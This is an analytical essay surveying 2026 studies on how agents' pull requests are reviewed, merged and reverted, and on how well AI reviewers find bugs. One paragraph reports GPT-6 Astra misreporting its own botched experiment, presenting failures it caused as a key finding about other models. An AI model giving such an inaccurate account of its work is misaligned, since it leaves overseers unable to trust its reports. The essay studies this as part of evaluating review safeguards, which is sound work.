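For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests from popular repositories, all with at least one human comment. In 35.7 percent they found a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 31.2 percent were closed for workflow reasons: they duplicated another pull request, had been superseded, or had gone inactive. The remaining 33.1 percent had no visible reason for rejection. Clear failures made up 48 percent of rejections for Codex and 24 percent for Devin, whose pull requests were more often closed for workflow reasons.

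Other samples also provide little information about the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 600 rejected pull requests and attributes 38 percent of the rejections to abandonment by reviewers, 31 percent to problems with the pull request as a whole, such as duplication, and only 22 percent to the code. In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9 percent of the pull requests had no clear feedback from a reviewer. Some of the reasons reviewers gave, including excessive size and a lack of confidence in AI, occurred only on agents' pull requests.

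Rejecting code just because an AI wrote it doesn't seem to be a general policy. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience and found that AI authorship alone was not grounds for rejection. Respondents wanted four things, all of which a correct patch can lack: a limited scope, a rationale that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a person who would maintain the code after it was merged.

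Merged pull requests are more informative about code that passes its tests. Peralta and colleagues read 364 of them and found that reviewers had intervened in 56, or 15.4 percent. In half of those, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer edited the code directly. The corrections commonly concerned missing tests, the setup of the automated checks or the repository's conventions, and less often the core of what the change did. These problems, which resemble those in the milder group of METR's rejections, would have remained if the agent had merged its own work.

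### What happens after the merge

If agents' code were much worse than people's, it should later need more reverts and repairs. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, checked for this in 37,623 pull requests that agents and people opened between December 2024 and July 2025, following the merged ones for 90 days.

| Author | Pull requests merged | Merged pull requests later reverted | Difference from people |
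|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | Fewer reverts |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | Not significant |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | Not significant |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | More reverts |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | Not significant |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | |

These figures aren't evidence that agents' merged code is worse overall than people's. Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and only Devin did significantly worse than people. The estimate for Claude Code is imprecise because it is based on only 267 changes.

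Kraishan also searched the added lines for security smells, which are patterns that often indicate a vulnerability, such as a password written into the code. He found at least one in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5 percent, but its pull requests were far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people. Measured per line, every agent's rate was negligibly different from people's. Because the search only matches lines that are present, it can't find a check that the author forgot, which is the kind of vulnerability that many of Braz and colleagues' reviewers missed.

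His third measure was churn, the number of later edits to the most-changed file for every 100 lines in the original change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but the size of the original changes could alone produce nearly all of that difference. Three later edits to a 52-line change give a churn of 5.8, while the same three edits to a 495-line change give 0.6. Claude Code's raw number of later edits was only negligibly lower than people's.

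The revert and churn figures also cover only merged changes, some of which reviewers had corrected first. Projects rejected 57 percent of Copilot's pull requests and 24 percent of people's. Developers reverted merged changes from Copilot and from people at similar rates, but this may reflect how well projects filter Copilot's work as much as how well Copilot writes it. A team that stopped filtering would also merge the changes that these projects rejected.

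Filtering by reviewers probably doesn't explain Codex's low revert rate, because Kraishan found recorded reviews for only 5.4 percent of its pull requests, compared with 51.2 percent of Copilot's. Developers may have given Codex easier tasks, or discarded its bad attempts before opening a pull request. The comparison with humans also mixes projects, because the agents' revert rates cover merged work from the whole collection, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones.

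Reverts are a weak proxy for defects even without these problems. Kraishan counted a change as reverted if a later edit to the same file had a message indicating a revert, so the removal of somebody else's change to that file could count. The method misses bad changes that developers rewrote without mentioning a revert. Teams also revert good code, for example because a feature isn't ready for release, and leave in defects that nobody has noticed. Most of the code quality problems in METR's experiment would probably never lead to a revert, because the code works.

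METR's result and Kraishan's are therefore compatible. Maintainers objected to about half of the patches that passed tests, while projects that merged agents' changes didn't revert them noticeably more often than people's within 90 days. Either reviewers keep out much of the worst code, or many of their objections concern problems that take longer to appear. These data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

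### Have newer models closed the gap?

Both studies concern models from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The closest recent evidence comes from FrontierCode, where the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8 percent on all 150. Cognition later revised the benchmark, then replaced it with a harder version that has stricter criteria and model solutions that change 89 percent more lines on average. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, gives scores on both.

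| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The top two models scored about 10 points lower on the harder version, and the other two about 20 points lower. Larger changes and stricter standards evidently reveal differences between the models that didn't show up on the older tasks.

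When the score is 45.5 percent, the share of patches that maintainers would accept may be higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a guide to the earlier revision, distinguishes the score from the pass rate, which is the share of patches that clear every blocker. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all can still lose points for style or readability, so the pass rate is at least as high as the score and can be well above it. For example, if 60 percent of patches cleared the blockers and earned three quarters of the points on average, the score would be 45 percent.

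FrontierCode also differs from METR's experiment in that no maintainer reads the patches and there is no baseline of human patches. Instead, software and a language model grade each patch against criteria that maintainers wrote in advance. If people's merged patches would also lose a third of the points, the best models would be much closer to human standards than they appear from their scores. Cognition also has a commercial interest in coding agents, although that gives it no obvious reason to make them look bad.

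Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded models by hand on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered a later round that included these newer models and found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is indirect evidence about code, since the tasks include graphic design and research planning, and in October the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgement.

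One of the October failures is nonetheless familiar from code review. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment ran to the end, so a test that checked only for completion would have passed. Finding the mistake required someone to ask why those answers were missing.

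## How much of agents' code does an independent person still read, and how closely?

Most pull requests that agents opened on public GitHub projects up to mid-2025 showed no sign that a person had read them. By early 2026, people reviewed merged agent work about as often as merged human work, but the reviewer was often the developer who had prompted the agent. There is less evidence on how closely people read. Reviewers approve more and comment less as they see more of agents' code, and it isn't clear whether they have become careless or have good reason to trust it.

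### Who comments on agents' pull requests

Duma and colleagues looked for review comments on 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found none on 61 percent. Only AI reviewers had commented on another 23 percent, so a person had commented on only about one in six.

That figure depends on which agents and projects are in the sample. In the same collection, Kraishan found recorded reviews for about one in 20 of Codex's pull requests and half of Copilot's. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories. The table converts their counts into shares of all pull requests in each group.

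| Who commented | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 12% | 24% | 14% |

In the shared repositories, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to get a review. A person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each. But people's pull requests were nearly three times as likely as agents' to be reviewed only by people.

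About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were steering comments, which instruct the agent rather than evaluate its code. A typical one tells the agent to fix a failed style check. On pull requests written by people, less than 2 percent of comments were of this kind. A steering comment shows that somebody was watching, but that person may have looked only at the failed check and never opened the diff.

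Duma and colleagues put nearly all the other human comments in a single category that includes both detailed criticism and comments like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). They had tried to separate the two, but the people labelling the comments disagreed too often. The 30 percent figure therefore overstates how often a person evaluated the code in writing.

Duma and colleagues' count may also understate how often a person read the code, because a reviewer can study a change for an hour and approve it without a word, and they had to count that as no review. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories and found that 62 percent of approvals contained no text. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes developers about code changes, so it benefits from the impression that nobody reads them. Still, a study that relies on comments will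 miss many approvals, both careful and careless.

### Does the prompter count as a reviewer?

Agarwal and colleagues followed reviews over a longer period, up to February 2026, in 2,860 repositories where both agents and people had opened pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12 percent, close to the steady rate of about 14 percent for people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues' data end in mid-2025, near the start of this decline, so the two studies conflict less than their main figures suggest.

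Among projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41 percent of their restructuring changes and 25 percent of their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects were judging which changes were risky. Leaving tests unreviewed may be a mistake, however. In the payment example, the agent's test would have looked harmless, but it is why the double charge passed the automated checks.

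Pull requests also took longer to merge. The median agent pull request took about 20 minutes in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while people's went from about five hours to eight.

All this suggests that projects have started to treat agents' work like anyone else's, but the results look different when we consider who did the reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the discussion, then averaged the results across projects.

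| People in the discussion | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the agent's prompter | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The shares with no human review are higher here than in early 2026 because the averages cover the whole period and weight all projects equally, regardless of size.

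Whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author and its prompter counts as a reviewer, 65.5 percent of agents' pull requests had an independent reviewer, against 48 percent of people's. If the prompter is the author and the agent is a tool, the figure for agents drops to 25.4 percent, about half the figure for people.

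The second way of counting is better for judging review as a safeguard, because a prompter who reads the diff might notice a stray file or an obvious slip but is badly placed to question her own request.

The fall in unreviewed pull requests is less reassuring than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review grew only modestly. Most of the change came from some human review of agents' pull requests that would previously have had none, not from more people joining the reviews.

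Independent review is more common in larger organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, counting only formal reviews by a person other than the pull request's author. From late 2025 to mid-2026, about 80 percent of merged pull requests with no trace of AI use had such a review. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

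The gap is small partly because developers often leave no trace of using AI, so some of the "non-AI" pull requests must contain agents' code. But the high rate in both groups shows that independent review can remain common even when developers use AI heavily. Many of the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' sample are probably too small to have a second person available, which would explain why even human-written pull requests got independent review only half the time.

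Bodkin and colleagues found an exception in 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, which they took as a sign of automation. These accounts come closest to a fleet of agents working on its own, and they get the least human review. In the full sample, an independent human reviewed fewer than 30 percent of their pull requests in the later quarters, down from about 50 percent in early 2024.

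### More code for the same reviewers

A reviewer may approve a change after reading very little of it, and the amount of code to read has grown quickly. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta, where the number of lines in a typical change rose 106 percent in a year and the number of changes per developer rose 51 percent. More than 80 percent of that growth came from agents. Together, the two increases imply about three times as much code per developer, so reviewers who spend the same hours on review have about a third of the time for each line.

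Developers say they are struggling with code review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August. They asked those who were already working before AI-assisted coding how reviewing had changed.

| Since AI-assisted coding began | More, or agree | Less, or disagree |
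|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Mentally drained by reviewing | 56% | 24% |
| Less patience and focus for reviewing | 53% | 19% |
| Authors who can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

One interviewee said of colleagues waiting for a review that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Another said that many people rubber-stamp pull requests. A third said he used to read less closely when he knew that the author wrote reliable code. He could no longer tell how much of a change the author had written or even looked at, so every pull request needed the scrutiny he would give an intern's.

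These answers come from one company, and fewer than one in ten of those invited to take the survey responded. Developers who find reviewing a burden may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covers all AI-assisted code, including code whose author checked every line. However, the developers were admitting to their own failing, so they are less likely to have exaggerated it.

Records from another company, described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), fit their account. After management told developers to double their output with AI, reviewers' silent approvals roughly doubled and absorbed most of the additional load, while AI review replaced part of the human review. AI-written pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review, so the rate of human review alone would not have revealed the strain.

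Bodkin and colleagues found that review comments also became sparser in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64 percent in reviewed pull requests with traces of AI use and by 54 percent in the others. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so the rate per line would have fallen sharply even if reviewers had written as many comments as before.

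Fewer comments per line do not necessarily mean worse review. Of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 71 percent said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, partly because AI now catches small faults before they see the code. One question about whether a payment should ever be retried is worth more than ten remarks about variable names. The measures also don't all agree. Rahman and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues found 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

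### Habituation or earned trust?

The studies so far compare groups of pull requests, so they don't show whether individual reviewers change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, 11,429 reviews in all, over about seven months in 2025. It put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles of experience.

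Reviewers approved in 27.9 percent of reviews in the first decile and 42.4 percent in the last. They requested changes half as often, with the share falling from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. In the remaining reviews, still about half of the total in the last decile, they commented without deciding either way. The average number of inline comments, which are attached to particular lines, fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

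The 14.5-point difference is between the two extremes, and it gives more weight to people who reviewed a lot. Yu and colleagues also compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half, and found that the approval rate rose by less than seven points. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

Yu and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller over the period, and reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. Their approval of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell from 38 percent in January to 29 percent in June, while their approval of agents' pull requests rose.

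That leaves two main explanations. Reviewers may have stopped looking hard after many approvals without trouble, in which case they now miss defects they would once have caught. Or the agents may have earned their trust, either because the code improved or because reviewers learned which kinds of change an agent handles well. In that case, reviewers are sensibly saving their attention for code that needs it.

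Yu and colleagues favour habituation over trust as the explanation for rising approval rates, because the reviewers whose rates rose most also cut back most on comments. They argue that if trust were the reason, reviewers would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads a good change carefully may have nothing to say about it.

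Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not tell whether a reviewer who approves more agent pull requests is seeing better code or reading less carefully. Suppose she approves 30 of her first 100 and 40 of the next 100. The agent may have improved, so that 40 of the second batch are sound and she read every one with care. Or only 30 may be sound, as before, and she approved ten bad ones without reading them closely. In both cases GitHub records ten more approvals and probably fewer comments, since a change she approves needs less discussion than one she sends back. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to check whether the additional ten were sound.

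They did try to separate the reviewer's experience from the date, reasoning that better agents would raise approval for everybody over time. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. This is evidence against a steady improvement in the agents, but it isn't conclusive, because each person's experience increases with the date. Experienced reviewers may also have been getting better code to review, because months of working with an agent had taught them to give it better instructions. The study doesn't separate reviewers who had prompted the agent from those who hadn't.

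Workload may also be a factor, since a tired reviewer with a backlog might approve more pull requests without trusting the agent more. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think pull requests waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them, but the records show only the total time.

Evidence from after the merge could help show whether agents have earned reviewers' trust or review has become lax, but so far it is mixed. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Rahman and Shihab found that developers modify agents' code less often than people's, but that the modifications are more often corrections. The lower rate of modification fits earned trust, while the larger share of corrections fits lax review. Neither result compares the changes a reviewer approved early with those the same reviewer approved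 late, which is the comparison needed to tell the two explanations apart.

### Do the comments get worse?

If reviewers were putting in less effort, their comments might become vaguer. Yu, Liu and Zhang tested this in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), using 10,104 inline comments from the same group of reviewers. They measured vocabulary variety, how predictable the words were, how often a comment referred to specific code, and whether it requested something or asked a question. None of the four declined with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first decile and 17.5 in the last.

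Taken together with the earlier study, this shows that reviewers wrote fewer comments, but that those comments were as long and specific as before. That fits earned trust better than a decline into "lgtm" would have, though it doesn't rule out habituation, since a reviewer who opens only half the files can still write good comments on those.

The researchers did find a subtler change when they used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A reviewer's later comments differed from the earlier ones by more than chance would produce. Different reviewers changed in different directions, so this doesn't show a general loss of quality. Part of the shift may be due to subject matter, since the mix of topics also changed as reviewers gained experience.

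Changes in the approval rate tended to come before changes in how specific the review comments were. The researchers had expected the language to deteriorate first and approvals to rise afterwards, which would have given teams an early warning. With the order reversed, a team that monitors the wording of its reviews would probably notice a problem only after approvals had risen.

### What engineers say about their own understanding

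*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) summarises a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, released in November 2026 by the engineering publication LeadDev. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer and benefits if engineering leaders believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed. Respondents described their organisations from memory.

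Eighty-two percent of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. This is a share of respondents, not of pull requests, so it can't be compared directly with the rates in the open-source studies. The reviewer may also be the developer who prompted the agent. Forty-seven percent of respondents said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. The two answers are compatible, since a pull request can get both kinds of review.

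They were much less confident about their understanding. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Fifty-eight percent said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. A reviewer in that last group adds almost nothing to the automated checks. One who understands only the intent would probably approve the payment retry despite the double charge, because the mistake is in the details.

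Sixty-eight percent of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 18 percent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Only 22 percent of organisations track the defects that reach production, so few would notice if these gaps were letting bugs through.

### How much protection this gives

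Human review protects against agents' mistakes mainly where an organisation requires a second person to review the code. The AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied show that this is possible even when AI writes a lot of the code. Without that requirement, usually either the person who prompted the agent reviews the code or nobody does, and a team can easily overestimate how well it is protected. Counting approvals can correct this only if the count excludes those given by the prompter or by an AI.

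How much an independent reviewer catches is harder to judge. Reviewers missed many planted vulnerabilities before agents existed, and they now have more code to read and, by their own account, less patience for it, so they are unlikely to be catching a larger share of the defects. But Monperrus's claim that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance is stronger than this evidence supports, since the evidence consists of comments, approvals and opinions. When METR asked maintainers to read agents' patches properly, the maintainers found reasons to reject about half of those that had passed the tests.

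An experiment could separate habituation from earned trust. Researchers would plant the same defects in agents' pull requests and give these to two groups of equally skilled reviewers, one that had already approved hundreds of agents' changes and one that was new to reviewing them. If the experienced group missed more defects, that would suggest its rising approval rate came from habituation, while approving faster without missing more would suggest its trust was earned.

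## Can an AI reviewer find the defects that people find?

AI reviewers now find most of the functional bugs that human reviewers find, and many that human reviewers miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on CRBugBench, a benchmark of known bugs. The best model caught four in five of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, and nearly two in three of those found only later. AI reviewers do worse on private company code and on maintainability issues. They also raise incorrect objections, which many benchmarks don't count.

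### Two ways to score an AI reviewer

To score an AI reviewer, researchers need a list of what it should have found. They can take that list from human reviewers' comments on the same change, or from bugs that developers later confirmed by fixing them.

Human review comments cover everything reviewers care about, including maintainability. They also include questions, matters of taste and remarks that the code's author rightly ignored, and they leave out every bug the reviewer missed. An AI reviewer scored against these comments gets no credit for finding a missed bug, so it can match the human reviewers but never beat them, and its score measures agreement with people as much as skill.

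Confirmed bugs are firmer evidence because somebody considered each one worth fixing. They also make it possible for an AI reviewer to outscore the people who missed them. But a list of confirmed bugs includes only those that somebody noticed. It also contains few maintainability issues, since hardly anyone files a bug report about a duplicate function. When an AI reviewer reports something that isn't on the list, it may be a false alarm or a real bug that nobody has discovered yet.

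### Scores against human comments

Two reviewers can describe the same fault in different words, so comparing the text of their comments works badly. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (March 2026) avoided this problem in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* by turning human comments into tests. They started with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests and discarded those that no test could check. A language model then wrote a test for each remaining comment. Each test had to fail on the submitted code and pass on the code after its author had addressed the comment.

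The c-CRAB benchmark has 234 tests from 184 pull requests. To score an AI reviewer, the researchers gave its comments to a separate coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which revised the code. If the revised code passed the test, the AI reviewer had evidently raised the same concern as the human reviewer. The benchmark includes only human comments that the coding agent could resolve when given the reviewer's original wording.

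Claude Code's reviews led to a pass on 32.1 percent of the tests, Devin's on 24.8 percent, PR-Agent's on 23.1 percent and Codex's on 20.1 percent. For 41.5 percent of the tests, at least one of the four tools' reviews led to a pass. The paper doesn't name the models behind these tools.

The tests are strict, which explains part of the low score. Most (192) inspect the text of the code instead of running it. In one pull request, a human reviewer asked the author to replace a field limited to 200 characters with an unlimited one. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it. The test checked for the name of the unlimited field type, so Claude Code failed. On the 42 tests that do run the code, three of the four tools each passed 38 percent.

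The tools commented more than people did on unusual inputs and missing tests, and less on design, documentation and maintainability. The researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84 percent useful, so a comment that matches no human comment may still be useful.

### Scores against confirmed bugs

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind METR's experiment with maintainers. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and had the AI reviewers review that pull request. The best systems found about a third of the 174 bugs. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. They saw only the diff and the pull request's title and description, and couldn't search the repository or run the code. Gemini Code Assist, a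 commercial AI reviewer, found 8.1 percent of the bugs, although the judges considered 78 percent of its comments useful.

CRBugBench is larger and tests newer models. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 popular open-source repositories. Half involve a bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge, and half involve a bug that people found only afterwards.

To find the bugs caught before the merge, Yang and colleagues collected 1.4 million review threads. They used simple rules to remove comments that were very short, that came from bots or the change's author, or that the author had rejected. They then sampled 90 threads from each repository, spread across its history, and had a language model discard any that weren't about a bug. This left 865 bugs.

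For the bugs found later, the researchers collected pull requests that fixed a reported bug, then looked up which earlier change had last touched the lines that the fix altered or deleted. This method, called SZZ, often identifies the wrong change, because the last change to a line may only have tidied it. The researchers therefore used a language model to check whether each identified change had introduced the bug. After they also removed vague bug reports, 689 bugs remained. They checked 40 bugs from the finished pipeline by hand and confirmed that 37 were real and detectable in review.

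Each AI reviewer received the pull request's title, description and diff, along with the repository as it was at the time, with later history deleted. It could search the repository and run the code, but nobody told it that there was a bug. It ranked its findings by severity, and three language models voted on whether any of them matched the known bug. The main score is recall at 5, the share of known bugs that appear among the first five findings. The score has a limit because developers won't read an endless list.

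| Model | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found later | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44.1% | $0.13 |

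The average rose from 47.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9 percent with Claude Opus 5 in July. Much of this gain came from reporting more findings per review, about six with Opus 5 compared with about two with Opus 4.6. If only the first finding counts, the average rises from 36 to 42 percent, a gain of six points instead of 24.

The earlier models had evidently left some correct findings out of their reviews. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a comprehensive list, its recall at 5 rose by about six points and its cost rose by 10 percent. The same request made almost no difference to Opus 5, which already reported more findings.

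### Why the benchmarks disagree

The main results range from about a third on CR-Bench-v2 to 72 percent on CRBugBench, but most of the gap disappears when the same model is compared on the same kind of bug. CR-Bench-v2 contains only bugs that people found after the merge. GPT-5-mini scored 33.4 percent on bugs of that kind in CRBugBench, and 33.7 percent on CR-Bench-v2 when it could reread and revise its review.

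The match is partly luck, because the projects and set-ups differ. GPT-5-mini could search the repository only on CRBugBench, where just its first five comments counted, while CR-Bench-v2 counted all of them. Still, a given model seems to score about the same on both benchmarks. CRBugBench's higher score comes mainly from testing a newer model and including bugs that human reviewers had already caught.

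c-CRAB's 41.5 percent measures something else. Its tests represent whatever human reviewers asked for, including documentation and project conventions, and they often require the same remedy as well as the same diagnosis. A tool could catch every functional bug in those pull requests and still fail many of the tests.

### Which bugs AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers miss more bugs in private code. Yang and colleagues built another 800 tasks from two repositories at one large company and tested four of the strongest models on them. Recall was up to 25.5 percent lower than on the open-source tasks, apparently in percentage points. In the open-source tasks, 46 percent of the bugs were visible in the diff alone, compared with 23 percent at the company. This difference explains only about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be due to specialist knowledge that the company never published. The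 models may also have seen the open-source projects in training, perhaps including the fixes.

The researchers used regression to estimate how each condition affects detection when the others stay the same. If a model has a 50 percent chance of catching a bug that requires knowledge from outside the diff, it would have about a 72 percent chance of catching an otherwise similar bug that is visible in the diff.

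A 50 percent chance would fall to about 37 percent for a much larger diff (one standard deviation on the paper's scale) and to about 34 percent if the pull request was a bug fix instead of a new feature. The researchers suspect that models focus on whether a fix works and miss what else it breaks. Changes that mix source code with tests and settings were also harder. Programming language and repository size made no significant difference.

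When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Across six large models, 95.6 percent of runs opened the file with the bug and 80.2 percent reported something about that file, but only 56.2 percent identified the bug. The models mostly read code, and only about 8 percent of their steps ran anything. Running code helped Opus 5 find some bugs that other models missed. In one task, it installed the necessary tools and built the program to prove that a file was missing from the finished product.

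Some models also relied on what the author had written. In a pull request to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the author explained in both the description and a code comment what a condition was supposed to do. The code didn't do it, but every model approved the condition. The payment retry could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way, because its author would describe it as making checkout more reliable and its passing test would seem to confirm that.

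People did better on maintainability, with odds of detection about 2.7 times as high relative to other bugs, while AI reviewers did better on severe bugs and on reliability, which covers crashes and corrupted data.

CRBugBench's method of selecting bugs could produce some of this pattern. It counts a bug as caught by people if it came from a review comment, and as missed if it came from a later bug report. Maintainability issues that reviewers miss rarely lead to bug reports, so they rarely enter the benchmark as human failures, while severe bugs that reviewers miss almost certainly do. However, Zhang and colleagues also found AI reviewers weak on maintainability, where the four tools passed between 8 and 27 percent of the tests, and stronger on functional correctness and unusual inputs.

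### Removing the person or the agent

CRBugBench's figures show what a team might lose by dropping either its human reviewer or its AI reviewer. For every 100 bugs in the benchmark, people caught 50 before the merge. Opus 5 catches about 40 of those and about 32 of the 50 that people missed, or about 72 in total. Together, people and Opus 5 catch about 82, which is the 50 that people caught plus the 32 that only Opus 5 finds.

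Removing the person loses about ten bugs, and removing the agent loses about 32. Neither catches the remaining 18.

Yang and colleagues chose 500 tasks with bugs caught before the merge and 500 with bugs caught after it, so the human score of 50 percent reflects that choice and doesn't measure skill. They report that the two kinds of bug were about equally common while they were building the benchmark. But they sampled and filtered the two kinds by different rules, so this is weak evidence of how many bugs reviewers catch in practice.

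We can redo the example for a better or worse group of reviewers if we assume that the agent still catches 79.6 percent of the bugs they catch and 64.2 percent of those they miss.

| Bugs people catch, out of 100 | Agent alone | Both together | Lost without the person | Lost without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69 | 75 | 6 | 45 |
| 50 | 72 | 82 | 10 | 32 |
| 70 | 75 | 89 | 14 | 19 |

In every row, removing the agent lets more bugs through than removing the people. On these assumptions, people would have to catch about 76 of the 100 bugs before removing them let as many through.

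The comparison favours the agent in some respects. It covers open-source code, where AI reviewers do better, and weights every bug equally. It also counts each correct finding as if somebody will act on it, even when it is fifth on a list whose other entries are wrong. However, the agent gets no credit in the benchmark for bugs that nobody else has found.

### Newer models and security flaws

Models released since Claude Opus 5 have also done well at finding security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Developers had merged every change before anyone reported the flaw. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three quarters of the vulnerabilities, with no statistically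 significant difference between them. The weakest model found 32.5 percent.

To earn credit, a model had to explain the cause of the flaw. In one case, part of a program had started to expect a different kind of index number, but another part still supplied the old kind and could reach the wrong table. A general warning about out-of-range numbers at that point in the code earned no credit. In 68 percent of misses, the model had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but had given the wrong explanation. A developer who followed such a report might still find the flaw, or might miss it while trying to fix a problem that didn't exist.

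All eight models missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, so combining their reviews wouldn't have caught everything. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the reviews, including its own. An older Claude model agreed with 96.9 percent of its verdicts, which makes gross errors unlikely but doesn't rule out a preference for Claude's style of explanation.

We can't learn much from the scores about whether AI reviewers beat people at security, because the benchmark includes only vulnerabilities that had already got past the project's developers.

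### False alarms and rejected good code

Recall doesn't count wrong findings, so a reviewer that objected to every line would have perfect recall and be useless. Limiting the list to five findings prevents that extreme, but Opus 5 reported about six findings for each known bug on CRBugBench, and the benchmark doesn't assess the others.

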